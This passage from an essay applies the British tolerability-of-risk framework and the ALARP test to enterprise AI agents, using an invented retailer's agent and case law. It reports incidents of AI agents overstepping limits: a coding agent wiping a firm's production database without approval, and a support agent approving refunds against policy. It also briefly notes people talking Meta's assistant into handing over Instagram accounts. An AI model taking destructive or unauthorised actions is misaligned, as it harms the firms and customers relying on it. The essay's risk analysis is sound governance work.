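# Tolerability of risk and the ALARP test for enterprise AI agents

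## What the test is and why a firm might apply it to AI agents

The tolerability of risk framework and the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test come from British health and safety regulation. Regulators and companies use them to judge whether a dangerous activity, such as running a chemical plant, may go ahead, and whether its operator has done enough to make it safer. A firm must make a similar judgement before it puts an AI agent into production. The agent works and the project team has fixed the faults it found in trials, but some risk remains, and someone has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use.

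The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes organisations that know what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do in a particular workflow. The playbook's remedy is largely organisational. Each agent has a named owner who assesses and accepts its risk, and the agent must meet minimum requirements before release. Each organisation still has to choose its own pass mark for those requirements. The British tolerability of risk framework is one possible way to choose it.

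### The agent, its risk and the parties

An enterprise AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that carries out a firm's tasks by using software tools, for example to read records or issue payments, with some freedom to choose its steps. That freedom separates it from older software. The World Economic Forum classes a fully scripted workflow as automation and reserves "agent" for cases where the firm can state the goal and the constraints but not every step. Agents are therefore useful for requests nobody foresaw, but no test before launch can cover everything they might do.

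Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen measures are in place. If a retailer caps the refunds its agent can issue, the residual risk includes wrong refunds below the cap and any larger ones issued when the cap fails.

At least two companies contribute to that risk. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent in its own business. The model provider trains and supplies the model the agent runs on. Other companies may sit between them, such as a software company that builds the agent on the provider's model and sells it to the deployer.

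The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, defines a dutyholder as the person or organisation that creates a risk, and holds that party legally responsible for managing and controlling it. The term applies only by analogy to a retailer whose AI agent issues refunds. Data protection and consumer law put their own duties on the retailer, but it is not a dutyholder in HSE's sense merely because its agent can lose a customer's money. It is also harder to identify who "creates the risk" when one company trained the model and another gave it access to the customer database.

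### Two ideas that answer different questions

HSE's tolerability of risk framework divides risks into three regions. It rules out risks in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are low enough that people accept them in ordinary life without much thought. Between the two is the tolerable region, where people put up with a risk for the benefits of the activity, on the understanding that whoever runs the activity keeps the risk under control. Calling a risk tolerable therefore does not mean that anyone is content with it or that work to control it can stop. HSE's numerical limits for the regions are based on the yearly chance of death, which is one reason they do not apply directly to risks involving refunds and customer records.

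ALARP is a duty to keep reducing risk. The dutyholder considers each further measure that could make the activity safer and adopts it unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is still required. The Health and Safety at Work Act, the main British statute on the subject, expresses the duty as protecting people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), which in everyday use means the same test as ALARP. HSE explains that the Act sets out what dutyholders must achieve and leaves them to work out how. This flexibility is part of the test's appeal for AI agents, whose controls change every few months.

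The regions determine whether a firm may do something at all, while ALARP tests whether the firm has done enough to reduce the risk. The two are easy to confuse because people at a launch meeting want a single yes or no. An agent whose risk falls comfortably in the tolerable region still fails ALARP if the firm has left out a cheap control that would halve that risk. If an agent exposes customers to a risk in the unacceptable region even after the firm has adopted every measure it reasonably can, those efforts don't justify the launch, and the firm has to give the agent less to do or not run it.

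The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable is part of health and safety law, and HSE describes its task as protecting people from ill health, injury or death caused by work. The three regions are the regulator's policy, rather than law, for thinking about such risks. Applying either the duty or the regions to a wrong refund or a leaked address would extend them beyond health and safety. A retailer that chooses not to do this breaks no health and safety law, provided its agent endangers nobody's health.

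The test also loses an outside check when a firm applies it to its own AI agents. HSE notes that for certain high-hazard activities a dutyholder may proceed only with HSE's consent, so an outsider has a say in whether the activity goes ahead. A retailer launching a customer-service agent makes that decision itself. It also sets the boundaries of the regions, estimates the risk and the cost of the measures, and judges whether it has passed. This seems to be one of the weaker points of the idea, since much of the harm falls on people who have no part in these decisions.

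### An invented example: the retailer's agent

All the calculations that follow use one invented example. A retailer wants to launch a customer-service agent that will handle 200,000 requests a year. The agent reads customer records, issues refunds and can close accounts. It does these things itself by calling the retailer's systems, rather than only drafting replies for an employee to send.

| What can go wrong | Who is hurt |
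|---|---|
| The agent refunds someone who has no claim | The retailer |
| It refuses a refund that is due | The customer |
| It shows one customer's record to somebody else | The customer whose record it is; the retailer too, if complaints or penalties follow |
| It closes the wrong account | The customer, who loses order history and perhaps stored credit |
| It lets an impostor take over an account | The customer first, then the retailer if it pays compensation |
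| It gives wrong advice about returns or guarantees | The customer who relies on it |
| It makes many small errors at once | Customers, and the employees who have to deal with the complaints |

Most of the rows involve harm to others, meaning loss that falls on customers, employees or third parties rather than the deployer. The retailer has good reason to count its own losses, and overpaid refunds will eventually show up in its accounts. But a customer who was wrongly refused £30 may shop elsewhere, and then the loss won't appear in the retailer's accounts. Volume also matters, because a fault that affects only one request in ten thousand would still reach 20 people a year.

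The failures also differ in whether anyone can undo them. The World Economic Forum advises firms to begin with workflows where errors have small consequences and are reversible. The retailer's agent only partly fits that advice, because the retailer can reopen an account or pay a refund late but cannot make an address private again once a stranger has read it.

### What has gone wrong in practice

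In April 2026 a coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a commercial product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), it was handling a routine task when it tried to fix a problem by wiping the data, without human approval. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* traces the deletion to a token, a digital key, that PocketOS had created for routine work on internet domains but that also allowed its holder to delete production data. The newest available backup was three months old. Car rental companies that relied on the software could not work, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

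Most of this comes from the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. The loss was also smaller than it first looked. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the data has since been restored, citing Crane and the company's infrastructure provider, a cloud hosting firm called Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway then broadened an existing policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours before destroying it. Because Railway could extend this control within days of the accident, the cost of doing so earlier was probably not grossly disproportionate under the ALARP test.

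The second case is closer to the retailer's agent. According to 404 Media's *Hackers simply asked Meta AI to give them access*, Meta announced in March 2026 that it was extending an AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords and do other account maintenance. By June, strangers had used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem.

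Meta secured the affected accounts and notified their owners, but a spokesman declined to say how many accounts were involved, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but disputed that this method was the cause. The article adds that the assistant performed actions that had previously needed a person's involvement. The employee who used to handle password resets was an expense, but could also notice when the person asking was not the owner. The loss fell first on the account holders, as in the retailer's impostor row.

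A third report describes a case almost identical to the retailer's agent, but in much less detail. Digital Today cites Suja Viswesan, a vice president for software cybersecurity at IBM, who described a customer-service agent that ignored its firm's refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The report omits the firm's name and the sum lost, so it is weak evidence. It also quotes Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, who said that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale, with small errors piling up before anyone notices. A retailer whose agent is slightly too generous might not notice for months, whereas PocketOS knew within hours that something was badly wrong.

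These cases show that the harms in the table do occur, and that the size of the loss depended heavily on the agent's permissions. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody reports the agents that issue refunds correctly.

### An earlier proposal to use ALARP for language models

The suggestion that ALARP might suit language models predates these agents. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method developed at OpenAI for assessing Codex, a model that wrote code. In a hazard analysis, a standard exercise in safety engineering, analysts list what could go wrong, judge how severe and how probable each hazard is, and use both to decide which hazards need attention first.

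Khlaaf and colleagues graded severity from minor to catastrophic and probability from improbable to frequent. Each combination fell into one of four classes, ranging from unacceptable, which requires stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately, through a class that senior managers must accept or reject, to acceptable without review. These classes resemble HSE's regions, but the boundaries are different and the severity scale is wider. The method was built around injury and death, and they found its usual definitions of severity too narrow for language models, so they added harms such as discrimination and "consequential error", which covers someone losing an important service because of a mistaken judgement.

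In one of their sample hazards, Codex tended to continue buggy code with more bugs. The analysts rated this critical in severity and probable, which put it in the unacceptable class. With controls such as security-scanning tools and better documentation, they lowered the probability rating one step, to occasional. That moved the residual risk into the class that senior managers must accept or reject. Those managers then need some way to decide whether to ask for another control.

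They recommended ALARP as an appropriate basis for choosing among mitigations, and described its key feature as balancing the safety benefit against the actual cost of implementation. That description leaves out the British test's gross disproportion standard, which would require a designer to keep a control that costs a little more than it saves, even though an even balance would allow dropping it. They also declined to rank the mitigations, because costs and trade-offs depend on the particular system, and they used verbal grades of probability because numerical data were not always available. A firm assessing an agent still faces both difficulties.

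The technology has changed considerably since the proposal. Codex did best on problems that fitted inside a single function, and a programmer could read its suggestion and discard it. The agent at PocketOS ran its own commands on a live database. Much of the risk from such an agent depends on which tools and data it can reach. The World Economic Forum likewise observes that one underlying agent can carry quite different risks under different arrangements. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote from the model provider's perspective, but the deployer, who issues the agent's access keys, now makes many of the choices they wanted ALARP to govern.

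## The three regions of risk

The framework grew out of the public inquiry into a new nuclear reactor, Sizewell B. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk from nuclear power that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Until then experts had tended to keep such questions to themselves, some because they thought the figures too uncertain for the public to grasp, and others because they thought discussion would only stir up objections. HSE instead wrote its paper for general readers and held that the people who have to bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable.

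A second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, examined the paper, and Michael Barnes QC proposed a limit for the public ten times stricter than HSE's. In its 1992 revision, HSE kept its own limit for industry in general and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (R2P2, 2001), still the standard statement of the framework, extended the approach from nuclear power to every hazard under the Health and Safety at Work Act.

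### What each region means

HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with the unacceptable region at the top and the broadly acceptable region at the bottom. How high an activity sits depends partly on the risk to each individual and partly on what HSE calls societal concerns. These are the public and political reactions that a hazard could provoke, for instance because it could kill many people at once or because it falls unfairly on vulnerable people. A hazard can sit high in the triangle even if each person's chance of harm is small. In the late 1990s, the British public's average risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or poisoning was only 1 in 1,510,000 a year. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. An AI agent that served most customers well but regularly failed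 those who write poor English might raise a similar concern.

Activities fall in the unacceptable region because nobody can find a control they trust to work in practice, or because no control will settle the public's concern. Outright bans are rare. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very hard to control. Another bars people under 18 from certain work with lead, and public concern for young workers was decisive in that case. HSE allows exceptions, such as for emergency crews, who may briefly face an intolerable risk while saving lives.

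People tolerate a risk for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods, convenience and services like electricity. In return, they expect someone to assess the risk on the best available evidence, keep the residual risk ALARP and review it periodically, since new knowledge or techniques can change what is practicable. For an AI agent, these reviews would be frequent because each new version of the model could change the risk.

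HSE regards risks in the broadly acceptable region as adequately controlled and does not usually ask for more.

Tolerating a risk differs from accepting it. HSE's nuclear paper defined accepting a risk as being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". R2P2 added that society as a whole tolerates a risk, and that some of the people exposed may still object to it. In the World Economic Forum's playbook, a named owner "accepts" an agent's risk. In HSE's vocabulary, the owner of the retailer's agent would be tolerating that risk, largely on behalf of customers who had not been asked.

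### Why the regions follow different rules

Regulators have used three kinds of criterion to decide how much safety is enough, and HSE found each inadequate on its own. An equity criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, usually as a limit that no individual's risk may exceed. Regulators who rely on it alone tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases. A utility criterion compares the benefit of each safety measure with its cost, but it doesn't limit the risk that one person may bear. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. In HSE's example, a furniture workshop would have to install the clean-room equipment of a medicines factory.

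The framework combines all three kinds of criteria. Equity governs the top of the triangle. Utility is the main criterion in the middle and at the bottom, where the requirement of gross disproportion tilts the balance towards safety. Technology-based criteria supplement the others in all three regions.

The equity rule at the top would matter to the retailer. Suppose its agent cut waiting times for nearly everyone but left a small group of customers with a high chance of losing their accounts to impostors. The launch might well pass a cost-benefit test, because the time saved adds up over 200,000 requests. An equity limit would still rule it out, because the limit caps the risk to each customer regardless of the benefits to others.

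### The limits for death

HSE arrived at its numerical limits largely by looking at risks that people already ran.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death | HSE's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this level, for workers | 1 in 1,000 | The most that any sizeable group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Unacceptable above this level, for the public | 1 in 10,000 | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
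| Broadly acceptable below this level, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 | The risk of electrocution at home |

When it set the workers' limit, HSE noted that only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers exceeded it. The limit for the public is ten times lower and applies to people who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE also proposes that the risk of an accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A firm that wants limits for AI agents has no comparable record of what customers have tolerated.

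A figure such as 1 in 10,000 means little unless the reader knows whose risk it is. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where averaging the risk over the whole population would be meaningless because only hang-gliders run it. R2P2 therefore uses a "hypothetical person", an imagined individual in some fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it or a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week near a chemical. Assessing one hazard usually requires several such people. For radiation outside a nuclear site, HSE suggests a child who is always in the nearest house, someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the most affected local food, and someone who stays at the worst spot throughout a release. The assessor must then check that the real people nearby fit these profiles, and may need stricter controls if they don't.

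This method also prevents an employer from making a hazard look smaller by replacing workers every few months so that nobody is exposed for long. It fixes the hypothetical person's exposure in advance, regardless of how many workers share the hazard.

The retailer would need the same device. Suppose its agent mishandles one request in ten thousand. A customer who makes one request a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that year, but a customer who makes fifty has a chance of about 1 in 200. An average over all customers would hide the frequent customer's higher risk.

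HSE does not put much weight on its own numbers. In R2P2 HSE describes them as "merely guidelines", to be read with common sense, and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". Its evidence is the record of British industry in 1999/2000:

| Industry | Workers' yearly risk of death | Margin below the 1 in 1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (not sea fishing) | 1 in 12,984 | 13 times |
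| Mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas | 1 in 14,564 | 15 times |
| Construction | 1 in 21,438 | 21 times |
| Services | 1 in 388,565 | 389 times |

These are averages for whole industries, so they make the margin look wider than it is for the most exposed workers. In the nuclear paper, HSE named roofworkers and coalface miners among the groups at higher risk within risky industries. The general point still seems right. HSE explains that it derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control. It adds that a hazard dangerous enough to reach those limits usually provokes public concern, which often influences the decision more than the limits do.

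Everyday decisions about risk therefore depend mostly on good practice. HSE starts by expecting a dutyholder to at least match the established controls for a hazard, whatever the risk estimate, and has found that this is usually enough. A firm that spent months arguing over where to draw the top line for its AI agents, and much less time on their controls, would have the wrong priorities.

### The legal duty applies in every region

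ALARP also applies outside the middle region of the triangle, though many people think it applies only there. They take the triangle to mean that a firm must stay out of the top region, must reduce risks to ALARP in the middle one, and may stop once it reaches the bottom one. HSE's early wording encouraged this mistake. The nuclear paper's three tests were whether a risk is so great that society must refuse it, whether it is so small that no further precaution is necessary, and, if it falls between the two, whether it is as low as practicable. HSE also wrote that once a risk is below the middle region, the regulator need not ask employers for further improvement.

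In R2P2, HSE states more clearly that dutyholders must reduce risks wherever it is reasonably practicable, including in the broadly acceptable region. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate regulator for Britain's nuclear sites since 2014, takes a stronger position in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). It says that this duty applies at every level of risk, and that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable. ONR uses the regions to decide where to direct its own attention. A few numerical limits do have legal force, such as the dose limits in the radiation regulations and the maximum exposure limits for some hazardous substances.

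ONR's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, likewise treats the legal duty as separate from the regions. A risk can be unacceptable even if the dutyholder has reduced it to ALARP, and broadly acceptable even if the dutyholder has not shown that it is ALARP.

An old store of radioactive material could pose a risk that is ALARP and still unacceptable. Its operator may have done everything practicable and the risk may still be above the upper limit, and closing the building would not remove the hazard. ONR allows a facility to keep operating above that limit only if the dutyholder shows that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. ONR then asks for a plan to reduce it later. The retailer could rarely use this argument, because it can switch its agent off, at least while it still has employees who can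 take over the requests.

The opposite case is more likely to come up with AI agents. Suppose the retailer's agent almost never closes the wrong account, and a confirmation message to the customer would make the error even rarer at almost no cost. The risk may already be broadly acceptable, but it is not ALARP without the message. ONR would probably leave a comparable case at a nuclear site alone, because its inspectors can do more good elsewhere. However, ONR warns that this is a pragmatic use of its resources and "not a green light" for dutyholders to forgo ALARP. The retailer has no other sites to inspect, so ONR's reason for leaving the case alone does not apply to it.

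### How companies misapply the limits

Even in the industries for which HSE designed it, companies often use the framework badly. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe the mistakes they saw as risk consultants to operators of hazardous sites. Their main example is layer of protection analysis, a method for checking whether the safeguards against one particular accident are strong enough.

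HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 per year applies to a worker's total risk of death, so it is a mistake to compare it with the risk from a single accident. If a plant has ten possible accidents and each carries a risk equal to the limit, a worker's total risk could be ten times the limit even though each accident passes when analysed separately.

Other companies confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a group. They tighten a tolerable risk of 1 in 100,000 for one worker to 1 in 1,000,000 for ten, even though a worker's own chance of dying does not depend on how many colleagues share the danger. An accident that could kill ten people needs a separate criterion, based on the number of deaths. Stanley and colleagues also found company targets that nobody had properly justified, and similar plants whose targets sometimes differed by orders of magnitude. As a result, some sites have too little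 protection and others have expensive systems they don't need.

The paper relies mainly on first-hand experience and does not count how often each error occurs, so the size of the problem is uncertain. It does cite an earlier HSE finding that companies generally justify their targets for these analyses poorly. The paper itself also shows how easily misreadings spread, since it calls the middle band the "ALARP region" and treats risks below 1 in a million as needing no further spending.

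They propose three fairly simple remedies. Assessors should check the risk to both the most exposed individual and the group. When they examine a single accident, they should lower the limit tenfold to leave room for the others, so the limit for a worker drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. They should also record which criteria they used and where those came from. Stanley and colleagues concede that the factor of ten is a rule of thumb that assumes about ten similar accidents per site. These remedies answer most of the criticism, because the errors lie in how companies apply the limits and don't show that the limits are wrong, but they don't help a company that has no sound limit to start from.

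The retailer could easily repeat the first mistake. Five of the failures in its table harm one customer at a time: a wrongly refused refund, a leaked record, a closed account, a takeover by an impostor and bad advice. If the retailer set a yearly limit on a customer's chance of serious loss and tested each failure separately against the full limit, all five could pass even though the customer's total risk was almost five times the limit.

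### The framework's status and what it means to borrow it

HSE still uses the R2P2 framework, although the document is 25 years old and HSE's website has replaced it with a link to the National Archives. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the framework onto web pages, and that it did not intend to change its principles. By June 2026 HSE was stating that the framework and its principles "have not altered" and that it still relies on them. HSE also states that the framework is not guidance for dutyholders, but acknowledges that some industry bodies use it to inform their own decisions.

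The version used in the nuclear industry, where the framework began, may change sooner. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) is an independent taskforce's report to the prime minister on nuclear regulation. According to the trade publication NEI Magazine, the taskforce wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to define a national standard for tolerable risk, to remedy what it sees as disproportionate and overly conservative decisions. The Treasury has said that the government is taking forward all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 (NEI Magazine, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*).

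A firm may still borrow the framework. In the preface to R2P2, HSE welcomes companies that want to emulate its approach, provided they allow for the different context in which HSE applies it. HSE sets its boundaries through long deliberation and negotiation, which are meant to reflect the values of the people affected, and it generally weighs a wider range of considerations than it expects dutyholders to weigh. A retailer that copies the triangle gets the three regions and the reasoning behind them, but it still has to choose its own boundaries for lost money and leaked records, explain where they came from, and find a way to consult the customers who would bear the risk. If its launch paper described the agent as "within HSE's tolerable region", the retailer would be claiming an endorsement that HSE has never given.

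## Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes largely from a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of the side fell and killed him. The side was very hard clay rock, and nobody had propped or lined it. It contained a hidden flaw, a fossilised tree with a slippery surface that had not bonded to the surrounding rock.

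The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed was liable unless he proved that avoiding the failure had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that the wall had looked firm and shown no sign of the flaw. It also argued that if this roadway needed supports, so did every roadway in every mine, and that supporting them all would cost too much.

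In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found against the Board. Only some roadways needed supports, and the Board had never worked out which. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and must do so before the accident. Owners clear themselves only if they show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, quotes the judgment's description of such a disproportion as "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

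The retailer's managers could easily repeat the Board's argument, saying that if an employee has to check one refund, then somebody has to check all 200,000 requests, and the agent is no longer worth having. Under Edwards, they should instead find out before launch which requests carry the risk.

### The two working questions

ONR reduces the test to two questions for the dutyholder: what more could be done to lower the risk, and why shouldn't it be done? ONR regards the answers as mainly reasoned argument, supported by figures where they help.

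On the second question, HSE presumes that the dutyholder will adopt the measure, so whoever wants to leave it out has to justify doing so. Many cases are obvious. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to save five employees from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

A firm can also get the first question wrong by listing only the measures it already likes. ONR expects dutyholders to start with the safest option, consider partial measures and combinations, and record what they rejected. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants and offshore platforms, adds that a dutyholder must adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. It can't choose a much cheaper option that protects people less if the better one is also reasonably practicable. So if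 the retailer rejects human approval of every refund as too expensive, it must still consider requiring approval only for large refunds.

### Good practice comes before calculation

Most dutyholders never need to calculate anything, because they can compare their controls with relevant good practice, the established controls that a regulator accepts as normally reducing a risk to ALARP. The people who agreed those controls have already weighed their cost against the risk, so a firm that adopts them need not do so again, although its legal duty remains.

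In the phrase "relevant good practice", ONR defines "good" as good enough to meet the legal duty, which is a lower standard than "best". "Relevant" means that the practice fits the circumstances, including the hazard, the legal requirement behind the practice and any constraints on the site. A control that is good practice for a chatbot answering questions about opening hours may be irrelevant to an agent that can pay out money.

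HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) sets out what a practice needs before HSE will recognise it. The practice should take account of the cost and feasibility of the controls as well as the risk. It should eliminate hazards or control them at source as far as possible, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It also needs a clear scope, so that people can tell when it applies. Removing an agent's power to close accounts would come closer to eliminating the hazard than instructing it to close them carefully.

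ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight each would probably carry in court:

| Rank | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved Codes of Practice | Special legal status. A court will find a prosecuted firm that ignored the code at fault unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in another way |
| 2 | Guidance published by the regulator | Persuasive, but without the special status of a code |
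| 3 | Other written sources, such as technical standards and guidance from government departments, trade bodies and professional institutes | Regulators may recognise them as good practice |
| 4 | Unwritten practice | Counts if an industry has clearly defined and established it |

Good practice is a regulators' policy concept and does not appear in the legislation. A dutyholder may depart from it if it can show that its own approach controls the risk at least as well. HSE warns its staff against treating a control as the required standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. If one bank has an employee read every message its agent sends, other firms don't automatically have to do the same.

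An Approved Code under health and safety law would not cover a wrong refund, so the retailer must start further down the ranking, with whatever standards and industry guidance exist for agents, though that guidance is still new. For a new technology, HSE expects dutyholders to follow whatever good practice exists, then ask what else would reduce the risk and weigh each further measure against its cost from first principles. Common sense is often enough for this. A firm deploying agents will probably have to make these comparisons more often than a firm putting up scaffolding, which has decades of settled practice to follow.

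### The arithmetic

When good practice and common sense don't settle a question, cost-benefit analysis can help by expressing both sides in money. The dutyholder may refuse a measure when:

(C − S) ÷ B > D

C is the cost of the measure and S is what it saves the dutyholder. B is the money value of the reduction in harm to others. D is the disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed to be grossly disproportionate. C, S and B must cover the same period, such as a year.

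How a retailer accounts for its own savings can affect whether it must adopt a control. Suppose a control costs £50,000 a year, saves the retailer £20,000 in mistaken refunds, and prevents £6,000 of expected loss to customers. Subtracting the savings from the cost leaves £30,000, five times the benefit to customers, so the retailer could refuse the control if the disproportion factor were 3 but not if it were 10. If it counted the savings as a benefit instead, the ratio would be £50,000 to £26,000, or about 1.9, and it would have to adopt the control under either factor.

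HSE recommends the first method. *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's checklist for inspectors held by the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), explains that the second method shifts the result towards safety because it multiplies the firm's savings by the factor along with everything else. The first method seems right for the retailer too, because the factor is there to protect other people and the retailer's own savings need no extra weight. If a control saves the retailer at least as much as it costs, its net cost is zero or less and there is no cost argument against it.

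### How large the factor should be

The usual disproportion factors come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested factors for different groups. HSE's inspectors of major hazards later adopted a sliding scale tied to the regions of the tolerability framework. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a single factor for member pipeline operators that have not set their own.

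| Proposed by | Risk | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Locke | Workers | Up to 3 |
| Locke | Public, low risk | About 2 |
| Locke | Public, high risk | About 10 |
| HSE, major hazards | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| HSE, major hazards | At the boundary of the unacceptable region | At least 10 |
| UKOPA | Pipelines | 10 |

The factor rises with the risk because the court in Edwards also held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. HSE leaves the number between the two ends of its scale to professional judgement, and none of these figures is legally binding.

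HSE's checklist includes an example of how to calculate what a company should be prepared to spend to remove a risk altogether. In the example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts estimate its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left to run.

| Harm | People | Value for each person | Chance over 25 years | Expected harm |
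|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | 1 in 4,000 | £6,250 |
| Serious injury | 40 | £140,000 | 1 in 4,000 | £1,400 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £11,000 | 1 in 4,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | | £8,200 |

HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely even for such a severe accident, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £82,000. It has to justify using a smaller factor. The money values are old. UKOPA's current minimum value for preventing a death is about £2.5 million, and at that value the deaths alone would contribute £12,500.

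The answer may look small for an accident that could kill 20 people. The explosion would cause £32.8 million of harm at these prices, but its low probability reduces that to £8,200. The probability is usually the least certain number in the calculation, and HSE notes that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

For this reason HSE expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the dutyholder varies the uncertain inputs to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the company refuses a £100,000 measure because it exceeds the £82,000 limit. If the explosion could plausibly be three times as likely, the limit becomes £246,000 and the refusal looks hard to justify. A retailer with a few months of trial data on its agent would face at least as much uncertainty.

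HSE's example also ignores discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that come later. HSE's guidance is to discount costs by 3.5 per cent a year but health and safety benefits by only 1.5 per cent, on the assumption that people value safety more as they grow richer. Over 25 years the difference can change the result of a close case. It would hardly affect the assessment of an agent's controls, which a firm may replace within a year or two.

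### What a firm may not count

A dutyholder may count as costs what it spends on buying, installing and running a measure, the training the measure requires, and any profit it loses as a direct result. But if a company fits a safety device during a shutdown it had already planned, it can't count the whole shutdown as a cost of the device. It also can't use the price of a luxury version when a plain one would do the job.

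The firm's ability to afford the measure is irrelevant. ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard regardless of its size or resources, though difficulty in finding the resources may affect the time or trouble a measure involves. Otherwise, people near a struggling company's plant would be entitled to less protection than people near a rich company's plant. By the same rule, a start-up could not justify leaving out a control on its agents by saying it lacked the money.

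Costs outside the dutyholder's own undertaking don't count either. If a safety measure at one nuclear site would force a neighbouring company to spend money, the dutyholder at the first site leaves that expense out of its calculation. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles agreed with nuclear regulators and industry, confirms that only the risk and sacrifice of the dutyholder's own business matter for the ALARP duty. This complicates the test when several companies share control of an agent.

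The UKOPA copy of the checklist excludes costs that fall on members of the public, so the retailer can't include in C the time customers lose waiting for a human to approve their refunds. Managers may well cite that delay as a reason against human approval. HSE does let a dutyholder subtract from a measure's benefit any new risk that the measure creates for other people. By analogy, the retailer could reduce B if late refunds did customers real harm, such as leaving them unable to pay a bill. It would need evidence of the harm, and impatience alone probably wouldn't qualify.

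HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for an ALARP decision or as a way to undermine existing standards. A firm also cannot use it to avoid a specific statutory duty, defend an intolerable risk or excuse poor engineering. A retailer therefore could not justify launching an AI agent with a cost-benefit spreadsheet alone, even a good one.

### Taking a control away

Reverse ALARP means using a cost argument to justify removing a control already in place. For example, a firm might calculate that maintaining an alarm costs far more than the harm it prevents, and then disconnect the alarm.

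HSE treats such relaxations as exceptional. They may be justified when the risk has changed, either because new evidence shows that a substance is much less toxic than people thought or because far fewer people are exposed to the danger. HSE does not list saving money as a reason. It does let a firm drop a control that the firm adopted voluntarily and that went beyond what ALARP required.

Proposals to remove an existing control also deserve suspicion for a practical reason. The firm has already paid to install the control, so only the cost of keeping it can count as a sacrifice. A control that would have been too expensive to introduce may therefore be worth keeping. The firm also has a record of how things went with the control in place, but may only be able to guess how they would go without it.

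Firms that launch agents will meet this problem more often than they expect, because many agents replace employees who acted as a control. Before Meta let its support assistant reset passwords, an impostor had to get past an employee to take over someone's account. If the retailer's staff now approve refunds and the agent would issue them without approval, launching the agent removes a control. The retailer should take the present arrangement as its baseline and show that the agent's other controls keep the risk as low as it is now. Treating human approval as an expensive new measure would ignore the protection its customers already have.

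### Objections to gross disproportion

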